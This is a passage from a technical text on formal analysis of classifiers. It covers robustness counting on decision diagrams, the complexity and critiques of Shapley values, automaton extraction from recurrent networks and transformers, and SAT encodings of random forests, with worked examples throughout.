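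Independence is a strong assumption. In the example of the lender that approves everyone in one district, treating district and ethnicity as independent would give both ethnic groups the same approval rate and hide the disparity. One remedy is to count separately for each group, using that group's own probabilities, which gives approval rates of 90% and 10%. The features then need to be independent only within each group.

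### Why satisfiability is not enough

A SAT solver finds one satisfying input or proves that none exists. One could count satisfying inputs by excluding each one found and running the solver again, but this would never finish for a class of $2^{200}$ images.

Some yes/no questions have the same answer for every classifier. As the comparison of classes showed, if a two-class classifier with binary features uses both classes, flipping a single feature changes the class of some instances, so it is more useful to count those instances.

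Sampling can miss rare cases, but it often gives a good estimate of a proportion. Ten thousand random instances are enough to estimate a class's share to within about one percentage point. Shi and colleagues also cite Baluta and colleagues, who used approximate counting to estimate robustness, with statistical guarantees, on images of 10 by 10 pixels.

### Robustness averaged over all inputs

The robustness of a single decision is a shortest-path problem on an OBDD. To average it over all instances, Shi and colleagues start from the class formula f and repeatedly keep only the inputs that survive any single flip. With $h_1 = f$, each round computes

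$$h_{k+1} = \bigwedge_X \left[(h_k \mid X) \wedge (h_k \mid \neg X)\right],$$

where the conjunction runs over all features X. An input satisfies $h_k$ exactly when it is in the class and at least k flips are needed to take it out.

For the neuron, the two conditioned formulas for A are B ∨ ¬C and B ∧ ¬C, and their conjunction is B ∧ ¬C. The same step gives A ∧ ¬C for B and A ∧ B for C. The conjunction of all three results is $h_2$ = A ∧ B ∧ ¬C, so only the instance A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 remains after the first round, and none remain after the second.

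Three positive instances therefore have robustness 1 and one has robustness 2, for a total of 5. Running the algorithm on ¬f gives another 5 for the negative instances, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25. The most robust instances are those that satisfy the last satisfiable formula in the sequence.

The algorithm needs a form that supports conditioning, conjunction, negation and counting, such as an OBDD or SDD. With 256 pixels, each round conjoins 512 conditioned diagrams. A single conjunction takes polynomial time, but the resulting diagrams can keep growing, so a round may take exponential time.

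When the classifier is an ordinary formula, the problem is PP-hard. For any CNF formula g and new variable L, setting L to false makes g ∧ L false, so every positive instance of g ∧ L has robustness 1. Their total robustness therefore equals the number of satisfying inputs of g.

Shi and colleagues trained two convolutional networks to tell ones from twos, with the same architecture but different random starting weights:

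| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all $2^{256}$ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The two networks differ in accuracy by little more than a percentage point, but in average robustness by a factor of three. On the test images the robustness ratio falls to 1.7, which matters more to someone who will use the network on handwriting, because most of the images in the overall average are noise. Network 2 also classified some test images correctly even though changing a single pixel would have changed the classification.

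### The Shapley value of a feature

Shapley values divide the credit for one decision among the instance's feature values. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a coalition's earnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP tool (2017) made them one of the most widely used ways to explain a learned model.

Let v(S) be the classifier's expected output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others are random. Now reveal the instance's values one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in expected output at the moment its value is revealed. For feature i among a set N of n features, this is

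$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If all inputs are equally likely, the neuron's expected output is 1/2 before any values are revealed. For the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, revealing any one value raises it to 3/4, revealing a second raises it to 1, and revealing the last adds nothing. A is equally likely to be revealed first, second or third, so its Shapley value is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. B and C also get 1/6.

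The three values add up to 1/2, which is the actual output (1) minus the average output (1/2). Shapley values always add up to this difference.

### A polynomial algorithm

The formula has $2^{n-1}$ terms for each feature. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that avoids listing them when the features are independent and the classifier is a deterministic, decomposable circuit. A set's weight in the formula depends only on its size, so the algorithm handles sets of the same size together. For each gate, it stores a list whose entry k is the sum, over all sets of k features below the gate, of the gate's expected value when those features are fixed to the instance's values.

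- A literal's list starts with its probability, followed by 1 if it agrees with the instance and 0 if it does not.
- A deterministic, smooth OR gate adds its branches' lists entry by entry.
- A decomposable AND gate multiplies its branches' lists like the coefficients of two polynomials, because any k features below it split into some from one branch and the rest from the other.

To find A's value for the neuron, we condition the circuit on A being on and on A being off, and compute a list for each:

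| Part of the circuit | No features fixed | One fixed | Two fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/2 | 1 | |
| ¬B | 1/2 | 0 | |
| ¬C | 1/2 | 1 | |
| C ∨ ¬C | 1 | 1 | |
| B ∧ (C ∨ ¬C) | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| ¬B ∧ ¬C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A on: the OR of the previous two rows | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |
| A off: B ∧ ¬C | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows differ by 1/2, 1 and 0. We weight these differences by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, as the formula requires, and add them to get 1/3. Multiplying this by A's value minus its probability of being on (1 − 1/2) gives 1/6 again.

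For a circuit of size s, this takes on the order of $sn^2$ arithmetic operations per feature. Arenas and colleagues also give a version that skips smoothing, and they extend the method to features with more than two values.

Their example classifier accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. One accepted paper has everything except the deep theoretical result. Following the guidelines scores 23/64, the framework and the applications score 15/64 each, and the missing theoretical result scores −9/64. The last score is negative because papers without such a result are less likely to be accepted.

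Bertossi and León timed this algorithm on a compiled binary neural network that labels blocks of houses as high or low in value from 13 binary features. They computed scores for 20 to 100 blocks in three ways: running the network repeatedly, running the compiled circuit repeatedly, and using the circuit's structure. All three gave the same scores, but the structural algorithm was much faster than running the network. Converting the network to CNF, the slowest step of compilation, took 1.3 hours, though they describe their converter as rather naive.

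However, thirteen binary features allow only 8,192 instances, so one could run the network on each, store the outputs in a table and compute every score from it. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works, but a fair test of its advantage would need a network with too many inputs for such a table.

### The link with expected output

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing the classifier's expected output.

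Subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the actual output gives the expected output. In the other direction, expected outputs alone are enough to recover the lists in the table. For any number z > 0, we can fix each of the m remaining features to the instance's value with probability z/(1 + z) and leave it random otherwise. If the list's entries are $v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_m$, the expected output under these new probabilities, multiplied by $(1+z)^m$, equals $v_0 + v_1z + \ldots + v_mz^m$. Repeating this for m + 1 different values of z gives enough linear equations to solve for the entries.

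In the neuron with A on, setting z = 1 raises the probabilities of B and ¬C from 1/2 to 3/4. The expected value of B ∨ ¬C becomes 15/16. Multiplying this by $2^2$ gives 3.75, which is indeed 3/4 + 2 + 1.

The equivalence determines how hard Shapley values are to compute for many kinds of model. They can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, forests that average their trees' outputs, OBDDs and d-DNNFs. Computing them is #P-hard for formulas in CNF or DNF and for networks with sigmoid activations. It is also #P-hard for logistic regression when the output is a probability, even with uniform inputs. The proof relies on counting solutions to the number partitioning problem, which was also used to prove that compiling a neuron is hard.

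### Approximation and its limits

Arenas and colleagues use the same sum to show that the circuit needs both of its structural properties. For any two-class classifier f and instance x, under uniform inputs,

number of satisfying inputs = $2^n$ × (f(x) − sum of the Shapley values).

For the neuron, this gives 8 × (1 − 1/2) = 4. A fast algorithm for computing Shapley values would therefore also give a fast way to count, and counting is #P-hard on circuits that are only decomposable or only deterministic.

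A randomised algorithm can approximate the number of satisfying inputs of a DNF formula to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. But Arenas and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for the Shapley values of DNF formulas unless NP = RP, where RP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors only on "yes" cases.

To prove this, they take a DNF formula φ, add a new feature X and consider φ ∨ X on an instance with X on. If φ is valid, X never makes a difference and its Shapley value is 0. Otherwise its value is positive. An estimate within a fixed percentage of 0 has to be 0, so the approximation could be used to decide whether φ is valid, which is a coNP-complete problem.

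The result still holds when every term has at most two literals and none is negated, although validity is then trivial to check. The proof for this case is much harder and relies on the difficulty of approximating the largest clique in a graph. For DNF formulas without negation, even deciding which of two features has the larger Shapley value is intractable under standard assumptions.

These results rule out estimates with a small percentage error, but not estimates with a small absolute error. Averaging over random orders and random inputs can estimate a Shapley value to within, say, 0.01. This is good enough to find the features with large values, but not to tell a tiny value from zero.

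### Dependent features, automata and tensor trains

When features depend on one another, there is more than one way to define v(S). Suppose S contains only income, and the person's income is high. The conditional version draws the other features from people with high incomes, the interventional version draws them from the whole population, and the baseline version takes them from one fixed reference instance. The conditional and interventional versions agree if the features are independent.

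Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing conditional Shapley values is NP-hard even for a classifier that outputs a single feature, if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution. It is #P-hard when the distribution is the rows of a dataset, even though a single pass through the rows gives the expected output. Under standard assumptions, these results rule out an exact polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees, which Lundberg and colleagues thought they had found.

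Interventional and baseline Shapley values are easier to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, gave polynomial-time algorithms for both on weighted automata. A weighted automaton reads a sequence and computes a number by multiplying one matrix per symbol. Decision trees, linear regression models and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs can be converted into this form. The features may follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next. Independent features and the empirical distribution of a dataset are special cases.

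The difficulty of computing Shapley values for a tree ensemble depends heavily on how the ensemble combines its trees. If it adds their outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. If it takes a majority vote, computing interventional Shapley values is #P-hard even with independent features. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues found that computing even baseline Shapley values is hard.

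Tensor trains, the compact form introduced earlier, resemble weighted automata, except that each position can have its own matrices. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proved that computing interventional Shapley values is #P-hard for general tensor networks but takes polynomial time for tensor trains. With polynomially many parallel processors, the time falls to a power of the logarithm of the input size, because neighbouring matrices can be multiplied in pairs, then the products in pairs, and so on.

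Converting a binarized neural network into a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$ times a polynomial, where W is the largest number of neurons in a layer and R is the largest number of favourable inputs that any neuron needs in order to fire. Depth appears only in the polynomial. With R = 10, the factor $R^W$ is 100,000 for layers of five neurons and $10^{50}$ for layers of 50. A deep, narrow network may therefore be manageable, but even a network with a single hidden layer can be intractable if that layer is wide, because it can encode any CNF formula.

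### Do Shapley values measure the right thing?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP tool's estimates with exact Shapley values on d-DNNFs. The estimates essentially never matched the exact values, and they almost never ranked the features correctly. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for that decision, and irrelevant otherwise. Some irrelevant features had nonzero exact values, while some relevant ones had a value of zero. They conclude that Shapley values are misleading as a measure of importance.

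Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A regression tree with two binary features has these outputs:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance X = 1, Y = 1, the output is 1, and X = 1 guarantees that output whatever Y is. With uniform inputs, the expected output is 3/4 if nothing is revealed, 1 if only X is, 5/4 if only Y is, and 1 if both are. Revealing X raises the expectation by 1/4 if X comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if X comes second, so X's Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Revealing Y raises the expectation by 1/2 if Y comes first and changes nothing if Y comes second, so Y's Shapley value is 1/4, and Y gets all the credit even though it doesn't matter for this output.

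The problem also occurs outside regression, so it does not depend on outputs as contrived-looking as the tree's. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even n ≥ 4, some Boolean function of n features has an instance where a relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.

One can reply that the two notions measure different things. For someone who doesn't yet know X, learning that Y = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. In the conference example, the missing theoretical result appears in no sufficient reason for acceptance, but it makes a paper less likely to be accepted, so its Shapley value is negative (−9/64). A feature's Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only if the feature doesn't affect the output on any instance.

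*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) anticipates this defence and points to how people read the scores. A user who sees a nonzero value is likely to think that the feature helped to produce this decision or could help to change it, but an irrelevant feature is never needed for either. I find the two positions compatible, because the values are mathematically sound but an unsafe guide to which features a decision depends on.

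The critics keep Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of v(S), and Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with a function based on the logical definition of an explanation. In the simplest game of this kind, v(S) is 1 if the values in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. X then scores 1 and Y scores 0 in the regression tree, and the neuron's three inputs score 1/3 each. In this game, a feature's score is positive exactly when the feature appears in some sufficient reason.

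The repair makes the scores harder to compute. Deciding whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in some sufficient reason, is NP-complete for OBDDs and d-DNNFs. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore point out that no score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can be computed in polynomial time on d-DNNFs unless P = NP. Standard Shapley values are fast to compute on these circuits partly because they do not track relevance. Marzouk and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and say they aim to analyse a widely used method, not to defend its foundations.

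### Reasons that are probably sufficient

Counting also allows a weaker kind of sufficient reason, a set of feature values that makes the decision likely instead of certain. For the neuron on A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, two values must be fixed to guarantee the decision, but fixing either one alone gives the same decision on 3/4 of the inputs with that value. Shi and colleagues contrast exact sufficient reasons with the "anchors" of Ribeiro and colleagues, which are sets of this weaker kind. The weaker requirement can make explanations much shorter, especially when the only counterexamples are rare inputs.

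Checking a given set on a d-DNNF takes only one conditioning and one weighted count. Finding a small set is harder, because the greedy algorithm for sufficient reasons no longer works. That algorithm relies on added values never destroying a guarantee, but adding a value can lower a probability.

Consider a classifier with three features that outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are on, and an instance with all three on. Suppose we require a probability of at least 60%. All three values guarantee the output, but deleting any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, so the greedy algorithm stops and returns all three. Yet the empty set is enough, because the classifier outputs 1 on five of the eight instances.

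For classifiers given as Boolean circuits, Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding whether some set of at most k values reaches a given probability is complete for NP with a PP oracle. The NP part comes from searching for a set, and the PP oracle is needed because checking each candidate requires counting, whereas checking an ordinary sufficient reason requires only a validity test. They also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest such set reasonably well unless P = NP.

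Compiling the circuit into an OBDD or d-DNNF makes each check fast, which brings the problem down to NP. The problem is still NP-complete, because finding a shortest sufficient reason is the special case where the required probability is 100%.

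## Models that read sequences, compiled into automata

The classifiers described so far have a fixed list of features. A recurrent neural network instead reads a sequence one symbol at a time, updating a vector of numbers called its hidden state, and can classify sequences of any length. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so even if we compiled one for every length up to 50, we could not use them to prove anything about length 51. The compiled form has to be a finite object that can read inputs of any length.

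A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Some states are marked as accepting, and a string is accepted if the DFA is in one of them after reading the last symbol. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses a DFA with two states to track whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged. Unlike an OBDD, which tests a fixed set of inputs, a DFA can return to earlier states and so can read strings of any length.

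The weighted automata described earlier in terms of matrices can also be drawn as states and transitions. Each transition has a weight, and each state has an initial and a final weight. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the weight of a string is the sum of the weights of all paths that read it. With suitable probabilities as weights, the automaton defines a distribution over strings. For example, an automaton with one state that produces the letter *a* with probability 1/2 and stops with probability 1/2 gives a string of n *a*'s the probability $1/2^{n+1}$.

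### Learning a DFA from a network

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, $L^*$, builds a DFA using membership queries, which test whether the network accepts a given string, and equivalence queries, which test whether a proposed DFA matches the network on every string. Shih adapted $L^*$ to learn decision diagrams from the same two kinds of query.

Suppose a network should accept strings with an even number of 1s but accepts only those with none or two. $L^*$ keeps a table of strings and endings, and records whether the network accepts each string followed by each ending.

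1. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 11, and rejects 1 and 10. Two states are enough to explain these answers, so $L^*$ proposes the parity DFA.
2. The equivalence query returns 1111, which the DFA accepts and the network rejects. $L^*$ adds this string and its prefixes to the table.
3. The network rejects both 1 and 111, but one more 1 gives 11, which it accepts, and 1111, which it rejects. $L^*$ adds the ending 1 to separate them.
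4. The empty string and 11 still look alike, but adding a 1 to each gives 1 and 111, which now differ. $L^*$ adds the ending 11.

| String so far | No ending | Ending 1 | Ending 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject |
| 11 | accept | reject | reject |
| 111 | reject | reject | reject |
| 1111 | reject | reject | reject |

The four different rows become four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more 1s. This DFA matches the network exactly. Given correct answers, $L^*$ always finds the smallest DFA, in time polynomial in its number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

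The difficulty is answering equivalence queries correctly. Without the string 1111, $L^*$ would have stopped at the parity DFA without revealing the network's fault. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes exact equivalence queries as almost always infeasible in practice. The usual substitute is to test random strings.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better substitute for an exact equivalence check between a proposed DFA and the network. They compare the DFA with a second automaton, built by dividing the network's hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state. The method explores both automata in parallel, and when they disagree about a string, it runs the network to see which is wrong. If the DFA is wrong, the string is a genuine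 counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits a region. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either one matches the network.

They tested the method on a network that had learned to recognise balanced brackets and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The extracted DFA agreed with the network on 99.98% of those strings and handled brackets nested up to eight deep. When random sampling answered the equivalence queries instead, the DFA agreed on 87.12% and handled brackets nested up to two deep. No DFA can handle every depth, because it has finitely many states and would need a different one for each number of open brackets.

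The search can be useful even if it never produces an accurate DFA. Another network classified email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method still had not produced an accurate DFA after 400 seconds.

### Questions that become graph searches

A DFA is a graph with states as nodes and transitions as edges. It accepts at least one string if and only if a path leads from the start state to an accepting state, so the emptiness question reduces to finding such a path. A breadth-first search checks for one in time linear in the number of transitions and also finds the shortest accepted string. If we swap the accepting and rejecting states, the same search finds the shortest rejected string, which for the faulty parity network is the string 1.

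To compare two DFAs, we run both on the same input and record the pairs of states they reach, much as we did for two OBDDs with the same variable order. This is the product construction. For the extracted DFA and the parity DFA, only five of the eight possible pairs are reachable:

| 1s counted by extracted DFA | Parity | Extracted DFA | Parity DFA | Next pair after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | even | accepts | accepts | one, odd |
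| one | odd | rejects | rejects | two, even |
| two | even | accepts | accepts | three or more, odd |
| three or more | odd | rejects | rejects | three or more, even |
| three or more | even | rejects | accepts | three or more, odd |

One DFA's language is included in another's if the second accepts every string that the first does. The extracted DFA never accepts in a reachable pair where the parity DFA rejects, so the network never accepts a string with an odd number of 1s. The reverse inclusion fails at the last pair, and breadth-first search finds the shortest string that leads there, 1111. Two DFAs are equivalent if inclusion holds in both directions. For DFAs with m and n states and an alphabet of k symbols, the search follows at most kmn transitions.

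A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Checking emptiness still only requires a search for a path to an accepting state. But swapping accepting and rejecting states no longer reverses the answers, because a string can have paths to both kinds. To test inclusion in a nondeterministic automaton, the standard method first converts it to a DFA with a state for each reachable set of original states, which can turn $n$ states into $2^n$. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can recognise strings whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, but a DFA needs 1,024. Equivalence is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely.

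### From the automaton back to the network

These searches prove facts about the extracted DFA. The facts also hold for the network if the two accept the same strings, but the approximate equivalence queries do not prove that they do.

Finite testing would be enough if we knew that the network behaved like a DFA of limited size. If two DFAs with m and n states differ, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. Here that limit is 4, the length of 1111. A network running on a real computer has finitely many states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a DFA with $2^{kD}$ states. But with 100 values of 32 bits, that is $2^{3200}$ states, far too many for the limit to be useful.

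Even this theoretical limit disappears with unlimited precision. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network with ReLU activations that assigns weights to strings is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. Their proof uses the one-state automaton that gives a string of n *a*'s the probability $1/2^{n+1}$. They build a network that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and assigns the same probabilities as the automaton until the machine halts. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts.

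Restricting the comparison to strings up to a given length makes it decidable but EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. If the network defines a proper probability distribution, one can ask whether the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount on any string within the limit. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that answering this question is NP-hard, even for finite-precision networks.

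Some networks seem to learn a small automaton. van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 hidden units on every parity string of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree, with separate states for different strings. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. The network then generalised to much longer strings, including strings of 10,000 symbols in tests. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output.

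In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) add proofs to this kind of evidence. Their networks control a device that moves around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They trained one on 25 recordings of binary additions of numbers with at most three digits, and it passed tests on 5,000-digit numbers. They extracted finite controllers by grouping nearby hidden states or, in another version of the network, by choosing the most probable transition. They proved that the extracted controllers correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. Other extracted controllers can simulate every Turing machine on binary inputs.

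The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under further assumptions. The first extraction method, for example, assumes that no further run of the network would change the extracted graph. In one test the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. Papazov and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always calculate how long the test inputs must be to guarantee that two such controllers are equivalent. They give a 14-state controller that correctly adds all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

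### Checking one property directly

An engineer checking only one property may not need an accurate DFA of the whole network. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) write the property as a DFA and check each DFA that $L^*$ proposes against it. If the proposed DFA accepts a forbidden string, they run the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the network violates the property; otherwise, the string is a counterexample used to improve the DFA. If the proposed DFA satisfies the property, they test random strings for any that the network accepts but the DFA rejects.

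They compared this method with two alternatives on 138 properties of 30 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per check:

| Method | Average seconds | Violations found | Average length of violating string | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed checking | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

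Random testing found the most violations, but its examples were about ten times as long as those from property-directed checking. Short examples are easier to understand, and a loop in the product automaton can extend one into a family of similar ones. In one case, the network wrongly accepted *abcee* and continued to accept the string when *abce* was repeated up to 100 times before the final *e*. The researchers found such families for 81 of the 109 violations.

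A reported violation is certain, because the network has accepted the violating string. A report that the property holds is only statistical, and with the settings in these experiments it means at least 99.95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of random strings violate the property.

That can leave a serious fault undetected. Suppose the property is that a network accepts only strings with an even number of 1s. The network tracks parity correctly up to 59 1s but accepts every string with more, so it violates the property on strings with 61 1s, for example. $L^*$ first proposes the parity DFA, which satisfies the property, and the random test then uses about 16,600 strings. If each string has a one-in-ten chance of stopping before each new symbol, and 0 and 1 are equally likely, the test has only about a 4% chance of finding a violation, so the network will probably pass.

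### Transformers

At each position in a sequence, transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use a mechanism called attention to combine information from other positions. They do not pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, so *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the method of Weiss and colleagues by treating the vector just before the output layer as the state. A Moore machine is a DFA whose states can have more than two output labels.

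They trained one-layer transformers on 32-symbol strings and measured accuracy on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. For strings of only 1s, the transformers were always right, and all three extractions recovered the correct machine. For parity, the transformers' accuracy was 45.8%, and the extracted machines agreed with them only 49.6% of the time.

The result for a task that tracks movement along a row of three squares falls between these extremes. All three extractions recovered the correct machine, but the transformers were right only 95.0% of the time. An extracted machine can therefore be misleading, because it would pass any correctness check despite the transformers' errors.

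Theory suggests that exact conversion will be impractical in general. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified transformer in which each position attends to only one other. They prove that a small transformer can check a counter that runs up to $2^{2^N}$, and therefore accept only extremely long strings. A DFA that accepts anything must accept some string shorter than its number of states, so a DFA equivalent to such a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger. Deciding whether a model accepts any string, or whether two models accept the same strings, takes polynomial time for DFAs but is EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers.

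Standard transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports a proof by Sälzer and colleagues that emptiness is undecidable for two-layer softmax transformers without positional encodings or masking. They left the one-layer case open. If the input length is bounded, deciding whether a two-layer transformer avoids a given output on every input is coNP-complete.

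### Stand-ins for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to texts, so a weighted automaton is a more natural approximation than a DFA. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build one from a one-layer transformer. The method uses a table much like the one in $L^*$, with a row for every possible beginning, a column for every ending and the model's numerical output in each cell. The rank of the full table (its number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that reproduces it. For the faulty parity network, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", the rank is 3, so the weighted automaton needs one state fewer than the DFA. This is because a row of zeros adds nothing to the rank.

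For a transformer, Agarwal and colleagues approximate the table with one of lower rank and bound the resulting error on strings up to a chosen length. But the number of rows grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the table needs 2.5 billion rows just for beginnings two tokens long. The researchers have not yet tried the method on real transformers.

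Another approach is to sample text from the language model and train a hidden Markov model on it. A hidden Markov model has an unobserved state that produces one token at each step. Hidden Markov models define the same distributions as probabilistic automata, and Marzouk and de la Higuera note that converting either into the other takes polynomial time. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) counts $h^2 + hV + h$ parameters for h states and V tokens, which is about 222 million for 4,096 states and 50,000 tokens. Computing the probability of a text takes time linear in the size of the hidden Markov model and the length of the text.

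*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists questions we can answer exactly about a hidden Markov model that stands in for a language model, such as how likely a text is to end within the next k tokens or to contain a certain keyword. For the keyword, we can use a DFA that accepts texts containing it and track the hidden state and the DFA state together, adding up the probabilities of reaching each pair. The result is only an estimate for the language model itself.

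That is often good enough for controlling what a language model writes. The language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the hidden Markov model estimates how likely each token is to lead to text that meets the constraint. A poor estimate can make the writing less natural, but a token that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy still gets probability zero, because the DFA can no longer reach an accepting state.

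*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) extends this kind of control to nondeterministic automata. In these automata, one text can have several accepting paths, so adding up path probabilities would count it more than once. A gate-by-gate count has the same problem when an OR gate is not deterministic. The method instead samples possible endings in advance and reuses the samples during generation.

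## Query languages and solver calls

An engineer with a single question about a classifier may not need to compile it. They can instead write the classifier as clauses, add clauses that contradict the expected answer, and run a solver. If the solver proves that no assignment satisfies all the clauses, the expected answer holds for every input. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample. The result is as exact as one from a compiled circuit. Writing the clauses is quick because they don't need the structure that makes circuits tractable, but the solver has to repeat the hard computation for each question.

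### A three-tree vote in clauses

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, give a forest of three small trees that predicts heart disease. Its features are blocked arteries (B), good circulation (G), chest pain (P) and weight. The trees compare weight only with 75, so a single variable W, true for weights above 75, can represent it. The encoding below, slightly simplified from theirs, has one auxiliary variable per tree, which is true when that tree votes "yes".

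| Part | Meaning | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | T1 equals B ∧ P | ¬T1 ∨ B; ¬T1 ∨ P; T1 ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬P |
| Tree 2 | T2 equals ¬G ∧ W | ¬T2 ∨ ¬G; ¬T2 ∨ W; T2 ∨ G ∨ ¬W |
| Tree 3 | T3 equals B if G is on, and P if G is off | ¬G ∨ ¬B ∨ T3; ¬G ∨ B ∨ ¬T3; G ∨ ¬P ∨ T3; G ∨ P ∨ ¬T3 |
| Vote | the forest says "no" | ¬T1 ∨ ¬T2; ¬T1 ∨ ¬T3; ¬T2 ∨ ¬T3 |

The last row rules out every pair of "yes" votes, so at most one tree can vote "yes". With 100 trees, the same approach would need far too many clauses, so practical encodings add more auxiliary variables to count the votes. Ji and Darwiche note that a CNF without auxiliary variables needs exponential size to express a majority. They add that one cannot compute a complete reason directly from the encoding because of these variables.

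Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic and can add up the trees' votes directly. Their purely logical encoding was much faster.

Boosted trees add up numerical scores, so MaxSAT suits them well. Suppose one tree adds 0.6 if A = 1 and subtracts 0.4 if A = 0, another adds 0.3 if B = 1 and subtracts 0.5 if B = 0, and the output is "yes" when the total is positive. To test whether A = 1 guarantees "yes", the solver looks for the lowest total possible with A = 1. This is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so "yes" is guaranteed. B = 1 does not guarantee "yes", because the total can fall to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

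For classifiers that have no convenient encoding, *ASTERYX* (2022) trains a random forest to imitate the classifier and encodes the forest instead. The solver's guarantees then apply only to the forest.

### One reason, or the smallest

The greedy algorithm for sufficient reasons needs one implicant test per feature, and a solver can perform each test. Consider a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote "yes", so the forest does too. The table's clauses demand a "no", and the solver checks whether they are satisfiable as the algorithm frees one feature at a time:

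1. With B free, the solver finds a "no" by turning B off, so the algorithm keeps B.
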